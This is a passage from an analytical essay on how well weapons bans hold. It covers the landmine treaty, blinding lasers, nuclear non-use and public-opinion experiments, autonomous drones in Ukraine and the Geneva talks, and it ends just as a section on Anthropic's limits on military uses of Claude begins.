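However, a low opinion of mines cannot fully explain why Norway stayed in the treaty, because the commanders of Latvia and Estonia largely shared Eide's view and their governments left anyway. Norway's history with the treaty probably mattered too. Delegates adopted the final text in Oslo in September 1997, and the charity Norwegian People's Aid clears mines around the world and argues that they have negligible military value. Finland, by contrast, joined only in 2012, after decades of planning to defend its long border with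 mines. It then destroyed about a million of them, roughly the number it now plans to make. Finland's history fits Legro's theory that armed services hold on to the weapons they have built their plans around, though the Finnish forces' 2022 statement counts against it.

Norway differs from the states that left in the danger it faces, its alternatives to mines and its attachment to the ban, so a comparison of the six countries cannot show which difference explains why it stayed. Norway's staying would be stronger evidence for the norm view if its own generals had asked for mines.

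### A ban that has held

In October 1995 governments added a protocol to the UN's treaty on conventional weapons that prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is publicly known to have used such a laser in battle. Campaigners often cite it in the talks on autonomous weapons because governments agreed on it before armies depended on blinding lasers.

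The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies. A blinding laser can put a soldier out of the fight, but so can a rifle, which every army has, and goggles can block some laser wavelengths. The protocol still permits the lasers armies value most, which measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, even if they blind someone by accident. It also permits lasers that dazzle only temporarily. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of using one to briefly blind a crew.

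Russia and Ukraine have both joined the protocol banning blinding lasers, and neither is known to have used them in their war, although Russia uses gas and both sides use mines. Probably neither side has found a task that requires blinding lasers, since one would expect at least some violations if only the taboo were stopping them. The protocol has held for three decades, but it has not been seriously tested.

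### The pattern

The table's estimates of advantage and substitutes are rough judgements, based as far as possible on what officials believed at the time, not on whether the ban held.

| Ban | Advantage as leaders saw it | Substitute | Was the rival a party? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking merchant ships without warning (1930, 1936) | Very large against an island state | None for Germany in 1939 or the United States in 1941 | Yes | Broken within weeks by Germany and within hours by the United States |
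| Bombing from the air (1899, renewed 1907) | Small in 1899, large by 1940 | None for Britain after June 1940 | Germany refused the renewal | Lapsed, and later restraint on bombing cities failed in 1940 |
| Antipersonnel mines (1997) | Modest, and disputed among officers | Partial, such as antivehicle mines, artillery and drones | No | Five neighbours of Russia left and Ukraine broke it, while other members stayed |
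| Cluster munitions (2008) | Moderate | Partial, such as ordinary shells in larger numbers | No | Lithuania left |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Small | Rifles and temporary dazzlers | Yes | Held |

The two limits that collapsed most completely covered methods that leaders could not replace and thought might win the war, while the ban that held covers a weapon with a cheap substitute. The submarine rule collapsed even though the rival had joined the agreement, so membership matters less than the bargain view suggests when a weapon's advantage is very large. Membership may matter more when the advantage is modest, since the ministers who took their countries out of the mine treaty pointed to an enemy that had not joined it.

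Mines fit poorly with a simple version of the competition view. Their advantage was modest and substitutes existed, yet most of the states that felt threatened dropped the ban. Fear was enough to make them leave, as it was enough to make Sweden vote for its railways during the Crimean War. Leaving was also an easy way to show Russia and their own voters that they were serious about defence. The table has only five bans, so one more case could change the pattern.

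### What a broken ban can still achieve

A ban that eventually fails may still have delayed a weapon or limited its use. The evidence for this is weakest for submarines. American crews trained before the war mainly to attack warships, and many captains were too cautious in the first year, so the rule may have slowed the submarine force. But the navy also expected the war to be decided by a battle between fleets, which would have led to the same training. The promise to spare cities had more effect. During the first winter of the war, British bombers dropped leaflets over Germany, and Britain did not begin bombing industrial targets there until May 1940.

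The mine treaty offers better evidence. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to ICBL-CMC. By 2020, 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made antipersonnel mines had stopped, according to Amnesty International USA. The long American restraint also suggests that the stigma influenced states outside the treaty, although in those years the United States fought no enemy against whom it badly needed mines.

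Casualties are harder to interpret. Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, accounted for half the total, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But Myanmar was still fighting a civil war in 2025 and Syria's had only just ended, and governments that expect to fight such wars are less likely to sign.

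The campaign has also changed which mines the United States allows itself to use. The Department of War's interim rules require every mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that disables it if self-destruction fails. A minefield that lasts a month endangers fewer farmers than one that lasts fifty years, though Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, regards the idea of a safe mine as a fallacy.

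Destroying mine stocks has had the most measurable effect. Finland gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, but it will not begin making mines until 2028. Poland's factories could start making them at the end of 2026 at the earliest, according to Common Dreams. Ukraine was supposed to destroy its last mines by June 2010 but still had a stock when Russia invaded in 2022.

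## Nuclear weapons: built by few, unused since 1945

Nuclear weapons could end a war in a day, which makes them the strongest modern candidate for a decisive weapon. Both sides cite them in the debate over whether competition forces states to adopt new weapons. Those who think it does point to the race to build the bomb and to the nine states that now have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Those who think states can hold back reply that more than 180 others do without the bomb, and that nobody has exploded one in war since 9 August 1945. Both could be right, because the first argument is about possession and the second is largely about use.

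### The race to build

The United States began its atomic bomb programme because it feared that Germany would get the weapon first. By late 1944 the Allies knew that Germany had no serious programme, but the war with Japan and the project's own momentum kept the work going. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist who then left the project on grounds of conscience.

The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project, made the bomb a top priority two weeks after Hiroshima and tested one in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a device in 1974. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb, and Pakistan tested its own in May 1998, about two weeks after a new round of Indian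 tests. Most of these states were copying a weapon that an enemy already had or seemed about to get, as Waltz would expect.

Governments tried to stop the race at the start. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material, inspect every country, and punish violators, with no state able to veto the penalty. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

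Each government asked the other to take the larger risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories under Baruch's plan while only the United States had bombs. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs under the Soviet plan without knowing whether Stalin was building his own. A bargain over a weapon this powerful needs almost certain detection of cheating, and Stalin's government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. Stalin may not have wanted a deal on any terms, since his own programme was already under way. Baruch had also made the plan harsher than the State Department study it was based on, so nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have answered a milder one.

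### Fewer owners than people expected

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time, and nine have them more than sixty years later. About thirty states have explored building a bomb, so most of those that considered it abandoned the effort.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made it easier for states to abandon nuclear weapons programmes. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants, so each could be more confident that its neighbours were not building weapons either. The treaty did not restrain the states that felt most threatened. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

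South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs in the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled around 1990 and told the public in 1993, and international inspectors confirmed his account. When the bombs were dismantled, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress. Many observers suspect that the government did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. The danger that had justified the weapons had largely gone, so Dafoe's theory explains the decision at least as well as a change of conscience does.

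### Protection by an ally

Many states that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had a substitute in the United States' promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In a hypothetical example, a state's yearly chance of invasion is 2 per cent if it is unprotected, 0.6 per cent with an ally's guarantee and 0.5 per cent with its own bomb. The bomb lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points for a state without an ally, but by only 0.1 for a state with one. If leaders lose faith in the ally and raise their estimate of the risk under its guarantee to 1.5 per cent, they would expect the bomb to lower the risk by 1 point, ten times as much as before.

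After the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee doubted its promise of protection and began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Washington then threatened to cut back the alliance, so South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and dropped the project. France had a similar American promise but built its own arsenal, because President de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

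Tannenwald argues that security guarantees cannot be the whole explanation, because Sweden and Switzerland lacked them and still went without the bomb. Both countries had once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as just the latest military technology, and she writes that no one there now thinks so. The examples are good evidence that attitudes changed, but they don't fully rule out the influence of American protection. Switzerland had NATO members on most of its borders, and Swedish officers quietly prepared to receive Western help in a war, so both countries had reason to expect some American protection even though they could not count on it.

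Security promises that don't commit a state to fight may be a poor substitute for nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia by 1996 in exchange for the Budapest Memorandum, in which no state promised to fight for it. Leaders elsewhere have since seen Russia invade Ukraine twice.

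### The American monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it could have used them to stop the Soviet Union from getting any. A few people suggested doing so. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons, and in August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech.

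The American nuclear monopoly gave less military advantage than it might seem. The United States had about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee of officers under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender nor keep the Soviet army out of western Europe. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC 68 rejected a preventive war because it would probably not defeat the Soviet Union and many Americans would find it repugnant. Since there were both military and moral reasons against war, it is unclear from this episode what the government would have done with enough bombs to win.

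### Korea

The Korean War was a harder test, because the fighting was bloody and America's enemies had no nuclear weapons. By mid-1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Late that year China entered the war and drove the American-led forces into a long retreat.

On 30 November 1950 Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using the bomb. He added that it was a terrible weapon and that he did not want it used on innocent people. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days to argue against its use. Truman had told advisers privately in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out "women and children and unarmed people". In December General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces in Korea, sent Washington a target list that would have required 34 bombs. Truman sent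 nine to the Pacific the following spring in case the war spread, but never ordered their use.

Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, spoke more freely about using atomic weapons. In February he suggested to the National Security Council that the area around Kaesong would be a good target for a small one. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in placing atomic weapons in a special category, and he wanted to break down the distinction. In May the council agreed that atomic strikes would be part of a wider war if the truce talks failed, but an armistice ended the fighting on 27 July. By then the war had killed about 36,000 Americans.

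| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bombs | Planners were saving the stock for a war in Europe | The stock grew from about 300 to more than 1,100 by 1953 |
| Poor targets | Chinese troops moved at night through mountains in small groups | MacArthur found targets for 34 bombs |
| Fear of setting a precedent or wasting the threat | Generals feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb look weak | Eisenhower's advisers planned for atomic strikes anyway |
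| Fear of the Soviet reaction | American supplies came through two ports that a few Soviet bombs could wreck | The Soviet arsenal was tiny in 1950, when American forces were in most danger |
| Taboo | Truman's words, Dulles's complaint and protests from allies | American planes burned most North Korean towns with ordinary bombs |

In the autumn of 1951 American bombers flew practice atomic missions over North Korea in an exercise called Hudson Harbor. Commanders learned that they could seldom find a large body of enemy troops in time to hit it, which supports the explanation that the bomb lacked good targets. The growth of the stockpile helps to distinguish between the other explanations. If a scarcity of bombs was the main restraint, officials should have become more willing to use them as the stockpile grew, and they did. But Eisenhower had also become president, and he disliked the special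 status of atomic weapons from the beginning.

The bombing of North Korean towns shows that concern for civilians did not generally restrain the Americans. Something about atomic weapons in particular seems to have mattered, if only to other people. Goddard and Larkin, in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, quote an official who noted at the time that even if an atomic attack achieved the same military results as ordinary bombing, "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different". A leader who held back for that reason may have had no scruples of his own. But allies and Asian governments would not have penalized the United States for using the bomb unless they already thought it was different from other weapons, so even a purely calculating president was responding to a moral belief.

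This does not show that the taboo was needed to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons, since a lack of good targets and fear of a wider war might have been enough. Korea and Vietnam were also wars that the United States could accept not winning.

Nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945, but few situations have tested that restraint. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and by the 1980s the world had nearly 70,000 of them. Tannenwald notes that the great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945 on the scale of the world wars, so nuclear war may have been avoided only because major war was. She adds that China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear powers, which suggests that they expected those powers not to use nuclear weapons. China had another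 reason for confidence in 1950, its alliance with the Soviet Union.

### Two explanations that are really five

Most scholars divide the reasons states have not used nuclear weapons into rational ones, chiefly fear of retaliation, and moral ones. Goddard and Larkin argue that this division hides important differences. Fear of retaliation depends on both the damage an enemy could do and the belief that it would strike back. Moral restraint can be an objection to nuclear weapons as such or to killing civilians. Scholars have also tended to overlook how people argue about which moral rule applies.

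The differences matter because armed forces are acquiring smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons. The warhead on America's main land-based missile has the force of 300,000 tons of TNT. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 300 tons and may land within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older weapons, but might kill as few as 700 with the newer ones.

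| Reason for restraint | Likely effect of small, accurate weapons |
|---|---|
| Fear of unbearable damage | Use becomes more likely, because leaders may expect milder retaliation |
| Belief that the enemy will retaliate | Use becomes less likely, because a threat of limited retaliation is easier to believe |
| Objection to any nuclear weapon | Little change |
| Objection to killing civilians | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
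| Argument over which moral rule applies | Depends on which side persuades more people |

In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on instruments of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that the West should build more precise nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin warn that if campaigners today object to nuclear weapons mainly because they are indiscriminate, opponents can similarly reply that the new ones are not.

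Their criticism is persuasive about the past, because any of the five reasons could have prevented nuclear use since 1945 and the record alone is not enough to distinguish them. Their own addition is harder to test, because if the outcome depends on who wins an argument, their account fits both use and non-use unless it specifies beforehand what makes one side win.

### Experiments on the American public

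Because there are so few real cases, researchers have turned to survey experiments, giving randomly chosen groups slightly different stories and comparing their answers. If people hold a true taboo, changing the military benefit of a nuclear strike in the story should hardly affect their answers.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether support for a nuclear strike depends on its military advantage. Participants read a fake news story about a nuclear-armed terrorist group in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on its base. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success. When the conventional strike was equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear one. When the researchers lowered the conventional strike's chance to 45 per cent, about half did. Each group had about 150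 people, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, so each figure could be off by six to eight points, but the difference is far larger. Opponents of the nuclear strike mainly feared it would set a precedent that might lead others to use such weapons against the United States or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino next wanted to recreate the choice of 1945. Polls had shown approval of the bombing of Hiroshima falling over the decades, to 46 per cent in a 2015 survey (Stanford News, 2017), but they had not asked people to choose between enemy civilians and American soldiers. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) described a hypothetical war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would probably kill 20,000 more Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

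About two-thirds of Americans surveyed preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians to an invasion. The share was 55.6 per cent for a nuclear strike with the same death toll and 47.7 per cent for one that would kill two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. At the same death toll, making the weapon nuclear lowered support by about a dozen points, which shows an aversion but falls far short of a prohibition. About 59 per cent said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president ordered it. When the researchers also offered a negotiated peace, 41.1 per cent chose it and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks.

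In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the same Iranian war scenario to test how much the number of American deaths matters. They surveyed 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024, in 14 groups of roughly 200. The expected American deaths from fighting on were either left unstated or put at up to 40,000, and the nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

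| Expected American deaths if the ground war continued | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 | Preferred a strike killing two million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike. If the groups were comparable, about 14 per cent of Americans would accept the smaller strike without being told it would save lives, another 36 per cent would accept it only if it saved enough soldiers, and half would refuse it even to save 40,000. That half may hold a taboo against nuclear weapons, or may object to killing 100,000 civilians by any means. Slovic and his colleagues did not include a conventional strike, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

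Adding a smaller strike to the options also increased support for nuclear use. Among participants who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, 27.6 per cent chose it. When the researchers added the smaller strike, total support for nuclear use rose to 40 per cent, and 169 people moved from the ground war to the smaller bomb. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". This directly supports the worry that less destructive nuclear weapons could weaken restraint. Support also depended on temperament. People who agreed with at least five of eight punitive opinions, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who agreed with none or one.

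### When weapon type still counted

In the Iranian scenario, the bomb is a way to end a war and save American soldiers. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) asks about a single attack instead. In January 2023, its 1,046 American participants read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia, and that the United States might strike a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The weapon could be cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear. The chance of success was 65 or 95 per cent, and the attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each participant judged ten pairs of strikes, with these features varied independently and at random.

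With the other features held constant, a nuclear strike scored 0.91 points lower than a conventional one on a five-point scale of approval. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57, and raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent increased it by only 0.18. When participants had to choose between a nuclear strike with the higher chance of success and another kind of strike with the lower one, 76 per cent chose the less effective strike. Afterwards, 71.4 per cent of participants called the number of casualties very important to their decisions, and 57.6 per cent said the same of the type of weapon. Their approval scores, however, suggest that a nuclear weapon put them off more than a massive death toll did.

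Fear of a counter-attack does not easily explain the result, because participants thought a counter-attack was about equally likely after any kind of strike. But they did not say how severe they expected it to be, and China and Russia have nuclear weapons, unlike Iran in the other experiments. The vague casualty descriptions are a more serious problem. Changing "some" deaths to "a massive amount" reduced approval of a conventional strike by about 0.7 points but approval of a nuclear strike by only 0.3. Many people probably assumed that a nuclear strike would kill huge numbers regardless of the description, so part of their apparent dislike of the weapon may be dislike of the deaths they imagined.

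The experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, surveyed 3,000 Americans and found that their preferences largely matched the laws of war, though nobody had mentioned the law to them. Only the wish to minimise American military deaths overrode those preferences. The Iranian war scenario gave respondents this reason to favour the bomb, and the factory strike scenario did not. Americans seem to have a real aversion to nuclear weapons that many would set aside to save their own soldiers.

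### From the public to the president

About 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War, close to the number of deaths at which half of the participants in Slovic and colleagues' experiment preferred a nuclear strike, but Truman and Eisenhower did not order one. The participants knew that the bomb would end the war, whereas the presidents' generals doubted that it would, and survey participants do not have to live with their decisions. People who answer in a few minutes also change their views easily. Other researchers lowered support for attacks on cities by reminding participants of the laws of war, and for nuclear strikes by vividly describing the aftermath. Goddard and Larkin worry that questions about precise nuclear weapons may teach participants to find them acceptable, and would prefer to study officials through war games.

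Public opinion could still matter if leaders pay attention to it. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, tested this on members of the British parliament and on American and British officials. Participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after an Iranian chemical attack had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops. Some read an invented poll in which 81 per cent of citizens backed nuclear retaliation, and others read one showing low support. Those who saw high support were significantly more willing to recommend a nuclear strike.

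The polls had less effect when the enemy had used nuclear weapons first. After an imagined North Korean nuclear attack, they influenced British officials but had no significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. Advisers reading a fictional memo may not respond as presidents would, and earlier studies found that officials dislike nuclear use more than the public does. But the experiment suggests that the public can push leaders towards using nuclear weapons as well as away from it, particularly when they are deciding whether to use them first, which is the decision that matters most to the taboo.

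## Are autonomous weapons being adopted despite moral objections?

The campaign against nuclear weapons began after two of them had destroyed cities. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want governments to ban these weapons before armies come to depend on them, as governments did with blinding lasers. The campaigners may have little time, because Ukraine is using software for more and more of the work that drone pilots used to do.

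A weapon counts as autonomous only if it chooses its own targets once activated. A drone that finds and attacks a lorry by itself is autonomous, but one that steers itself into a lorry its pilot has marked is not. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few people object because the targets are machines. The moral dispute is mostly about weapons that would choose people as targets.

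### Why jamming makes armies want autonomy

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine send live video to a pilot, who steers them by radio from several kilometres away. The enemy can jam the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming tends to work best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot, so the link often fails in the last stretch of the flight.

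Software can take over at that point. Once the pilot locks on to a target on the screen, a small computer on the drone tracks it through the camera and steers towards it. The drone no longer needs the link, so the jammer has no effect.

Suppose a drone pilot with a working link hits the target 80 per cent of the time, and jamming breaks the link in 60 per cent of attacks. Without guidance software, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of attacks hit. If software takes over when the link fails and hits 70 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74, and a unit needs about 1.4 drones for each hit instead of 3.1. Without jamming, the software would add nothing, because it hits less often than the pilot.

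Both armies also have a substitute, a drone that its pilot controls through a thin, trailing glass-fibre cable. Nobody can jam the cable, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

The need for fast reactions and a shortage of pilots add to the demand for autonomy. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said AI takes over when the operator is too far away or cannot react within fractions of a second. Each pilot also needs training and flies only one drone at a time. Software that handles the final approach lets a less skilled pilot hit a target, and software that could also find the target would let one person launch many drones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at about 95 per cent and has called for an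 "Army of Robots".

### How much Ukraine's drones do alone

The number of Ukrainian strikes that used AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, as quoted in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. They gave no starting figure, so these strikes may still be a small share of the total. For example, if one drone strike in a thousand had used AI guidance in January and the total had stayed the same, the share would now be one in a hundred.

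According to RBC-Ukraine, the ministry and Brave1 also ran the first large trial of guidance modules against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit at least twice in three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase.

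The organisers did not give hit rates, but the pass rate allows a rough estimate. A drone that hits with probability p passes with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a pass rate of six in seven corresponds to a p of about 0.76 if all the modules were equally good. With only seven companies, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.96. Hit rates in combat are probably lower, because the trial had no enemy shooting at the drones or hiding the vehicle.

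| What a person decides | What the software does | Use in Ukraine | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the drone to impact | Nothing, or only steadies the flight | Common | No |
| Chooses the target | Steers the final approach | Growing fast, including in drones that intercept other drones | No |
| Chooses the area and the kind of target | Searches, recognises and attacks | Reported in some long-range strikes, with unclear human supervision | Yes |

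The tenfold rise seems to be mostly in the middle row, which covers weapons that still attack a target a person chose. For the bottom row, it is not publicly known how often Ukrainian or Russian drones choose their own targets, how often a person could still have stopped them, or how often they hit the wrong thing. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few instances but armies have not used them widely, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda said the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a box around it before the person notices it. A person still approves the attack in that case, but the software has effectively suggested whom to attack.

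Ukrainian specialists have military reasons for keeping an operator. One expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term, but said their role may be only to guide the drone to the right area, where it searches by itself. Such a drone would already meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

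### The moral case and the reply

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. Without knowing this, that person cannot judge the particular attack, so the software would have to. Software is badly suited to some of these judgements. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's AI compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. It could therefore mistake a soldier who is trying to surrender for one who is not, because the two may look much alike.

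Accountability is a further problem. If an autonomous weapon kills a family, the commander did not choose them as targets, the programmer did not foresee their deaths, and the weapon itself cannot be held responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also listed indiscriminate attacks and biased algorithms among the dangers. Some opponents argue that even a weapon that never made mistakes would violate human dignity, because no person would have considered the life it took.

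The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians because machines do not feel the panic, fatigue or desire for revenge that can lead soldiers to commit war crimes. A machine also does not have to shoot first to save itself, so it could wait until it was sure of its target.

Arkin's reply answers the objection about mistakes only if the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions. Checking that would require figures on mistaken attacks by both, which armies seldom publish. The reply also assumes that commanders would set the weapon to wait when a target is uncertain, although waiting gives the enemy time to escape.

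Better accuracy does not answer the objection about dignity. But people who raise it have to explain why an autonomous weapon is worse than an artillery shell fired at a map square, which also kills people whom nobody has considered individually. They can answer that a gunner at least decided to attack that place at that moment. Landmines, which most states have banned, are a closer comparison because the victim sets them off.

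A country under attack may consider these moral objections irrelevant. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, asks whether ethics is a luxury for such a country. As Pfaff argued, a state also has a moral duty to protect its citizens, and Ukraine's officials can reasonably believe that refusing the software would lead to more innocent deaths than using it.

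### Do people accept the weapons if they work better?

Moral objections to autonomous weapons should weaken as the weapons improve if people object to mistakes, but not if they object to delegating killing to machines. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments like those on nuclear weapons.

Political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two experiments on Americans for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Participants became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that campaigners should be careful about claiming that the public rejects these weapons, because people's views depend on the circumstances they have in mind.

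In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three possible reasons for opposition to autonomous weapons in a large American sample: the risk of accidents, doubt about who would be responsible for them, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether participants thought the weapon made more errors than one operated by a person. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose such weapons.

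Most Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons therefore looks more like prudence than a taboo. Their views on nuclear weapons are similar, in that they would accept a strike that saved enough soldiers. The experiments may overstate how easily opinion would shift, because participants read the error rate as a fact, whereas the public would hear armies and campaigners dispute it. Most participants had probably thought little about the weapons beforehand. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes took years of protest to form, and nobody can tell from these surveys whether a stigma against autonomous weapons could grow the same way.

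### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The talks made progress on substance before the convention's review conference in November 2026. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate the weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year.

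Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. During the conference, more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Opponents of new rules argue that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and is adequate. Activists put most of the blame on Russia, and say that both Russia and the United States want to develop the weapons without restrictions.

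The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and agreed only that the experts should work for two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and said the risks had grown throughout 2026. Procedural disputes stopped the delegates from formally reviewing the convention's existing protocols.

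The argument that existing law is enough has some force, since that law forbids a commander to launch a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But relying on existing law leaves each army to decide for itself whether its software is good enough. It also suits states that lead in the technology, much as the powers of 1899 accepted a ban on gas shells because they thought they would lose nothing by it.

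A binding treaty would face problems that the ban on blinding lasers did not. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software, which an army can change overnight. An inspector who examined the software would learn how to fool it. The combination of these two problems led Vaynman and Volpe to expect almost no agreements on military AI.

Schelling thought a lasting limit needs a clear line, which is also hard to draw for autonomous weapons. "No weapon may choose a human target" is clear as written, but in Ukraine the pilot's role is gradually shrinking, from steering to marking a target to naming an area. Demands for "meaningful" human control leave each side guessing how much control the other thinks is enough.

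Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested, and avoid the consensus rule, as Canada did with landmines. The result would probably be similar, with many states joining, the main military powers staying out, and members that felt threatened by those powers having a reason to leave.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-known refusal came in 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, rather than from a government. Anthropic had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms let them use Claude for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

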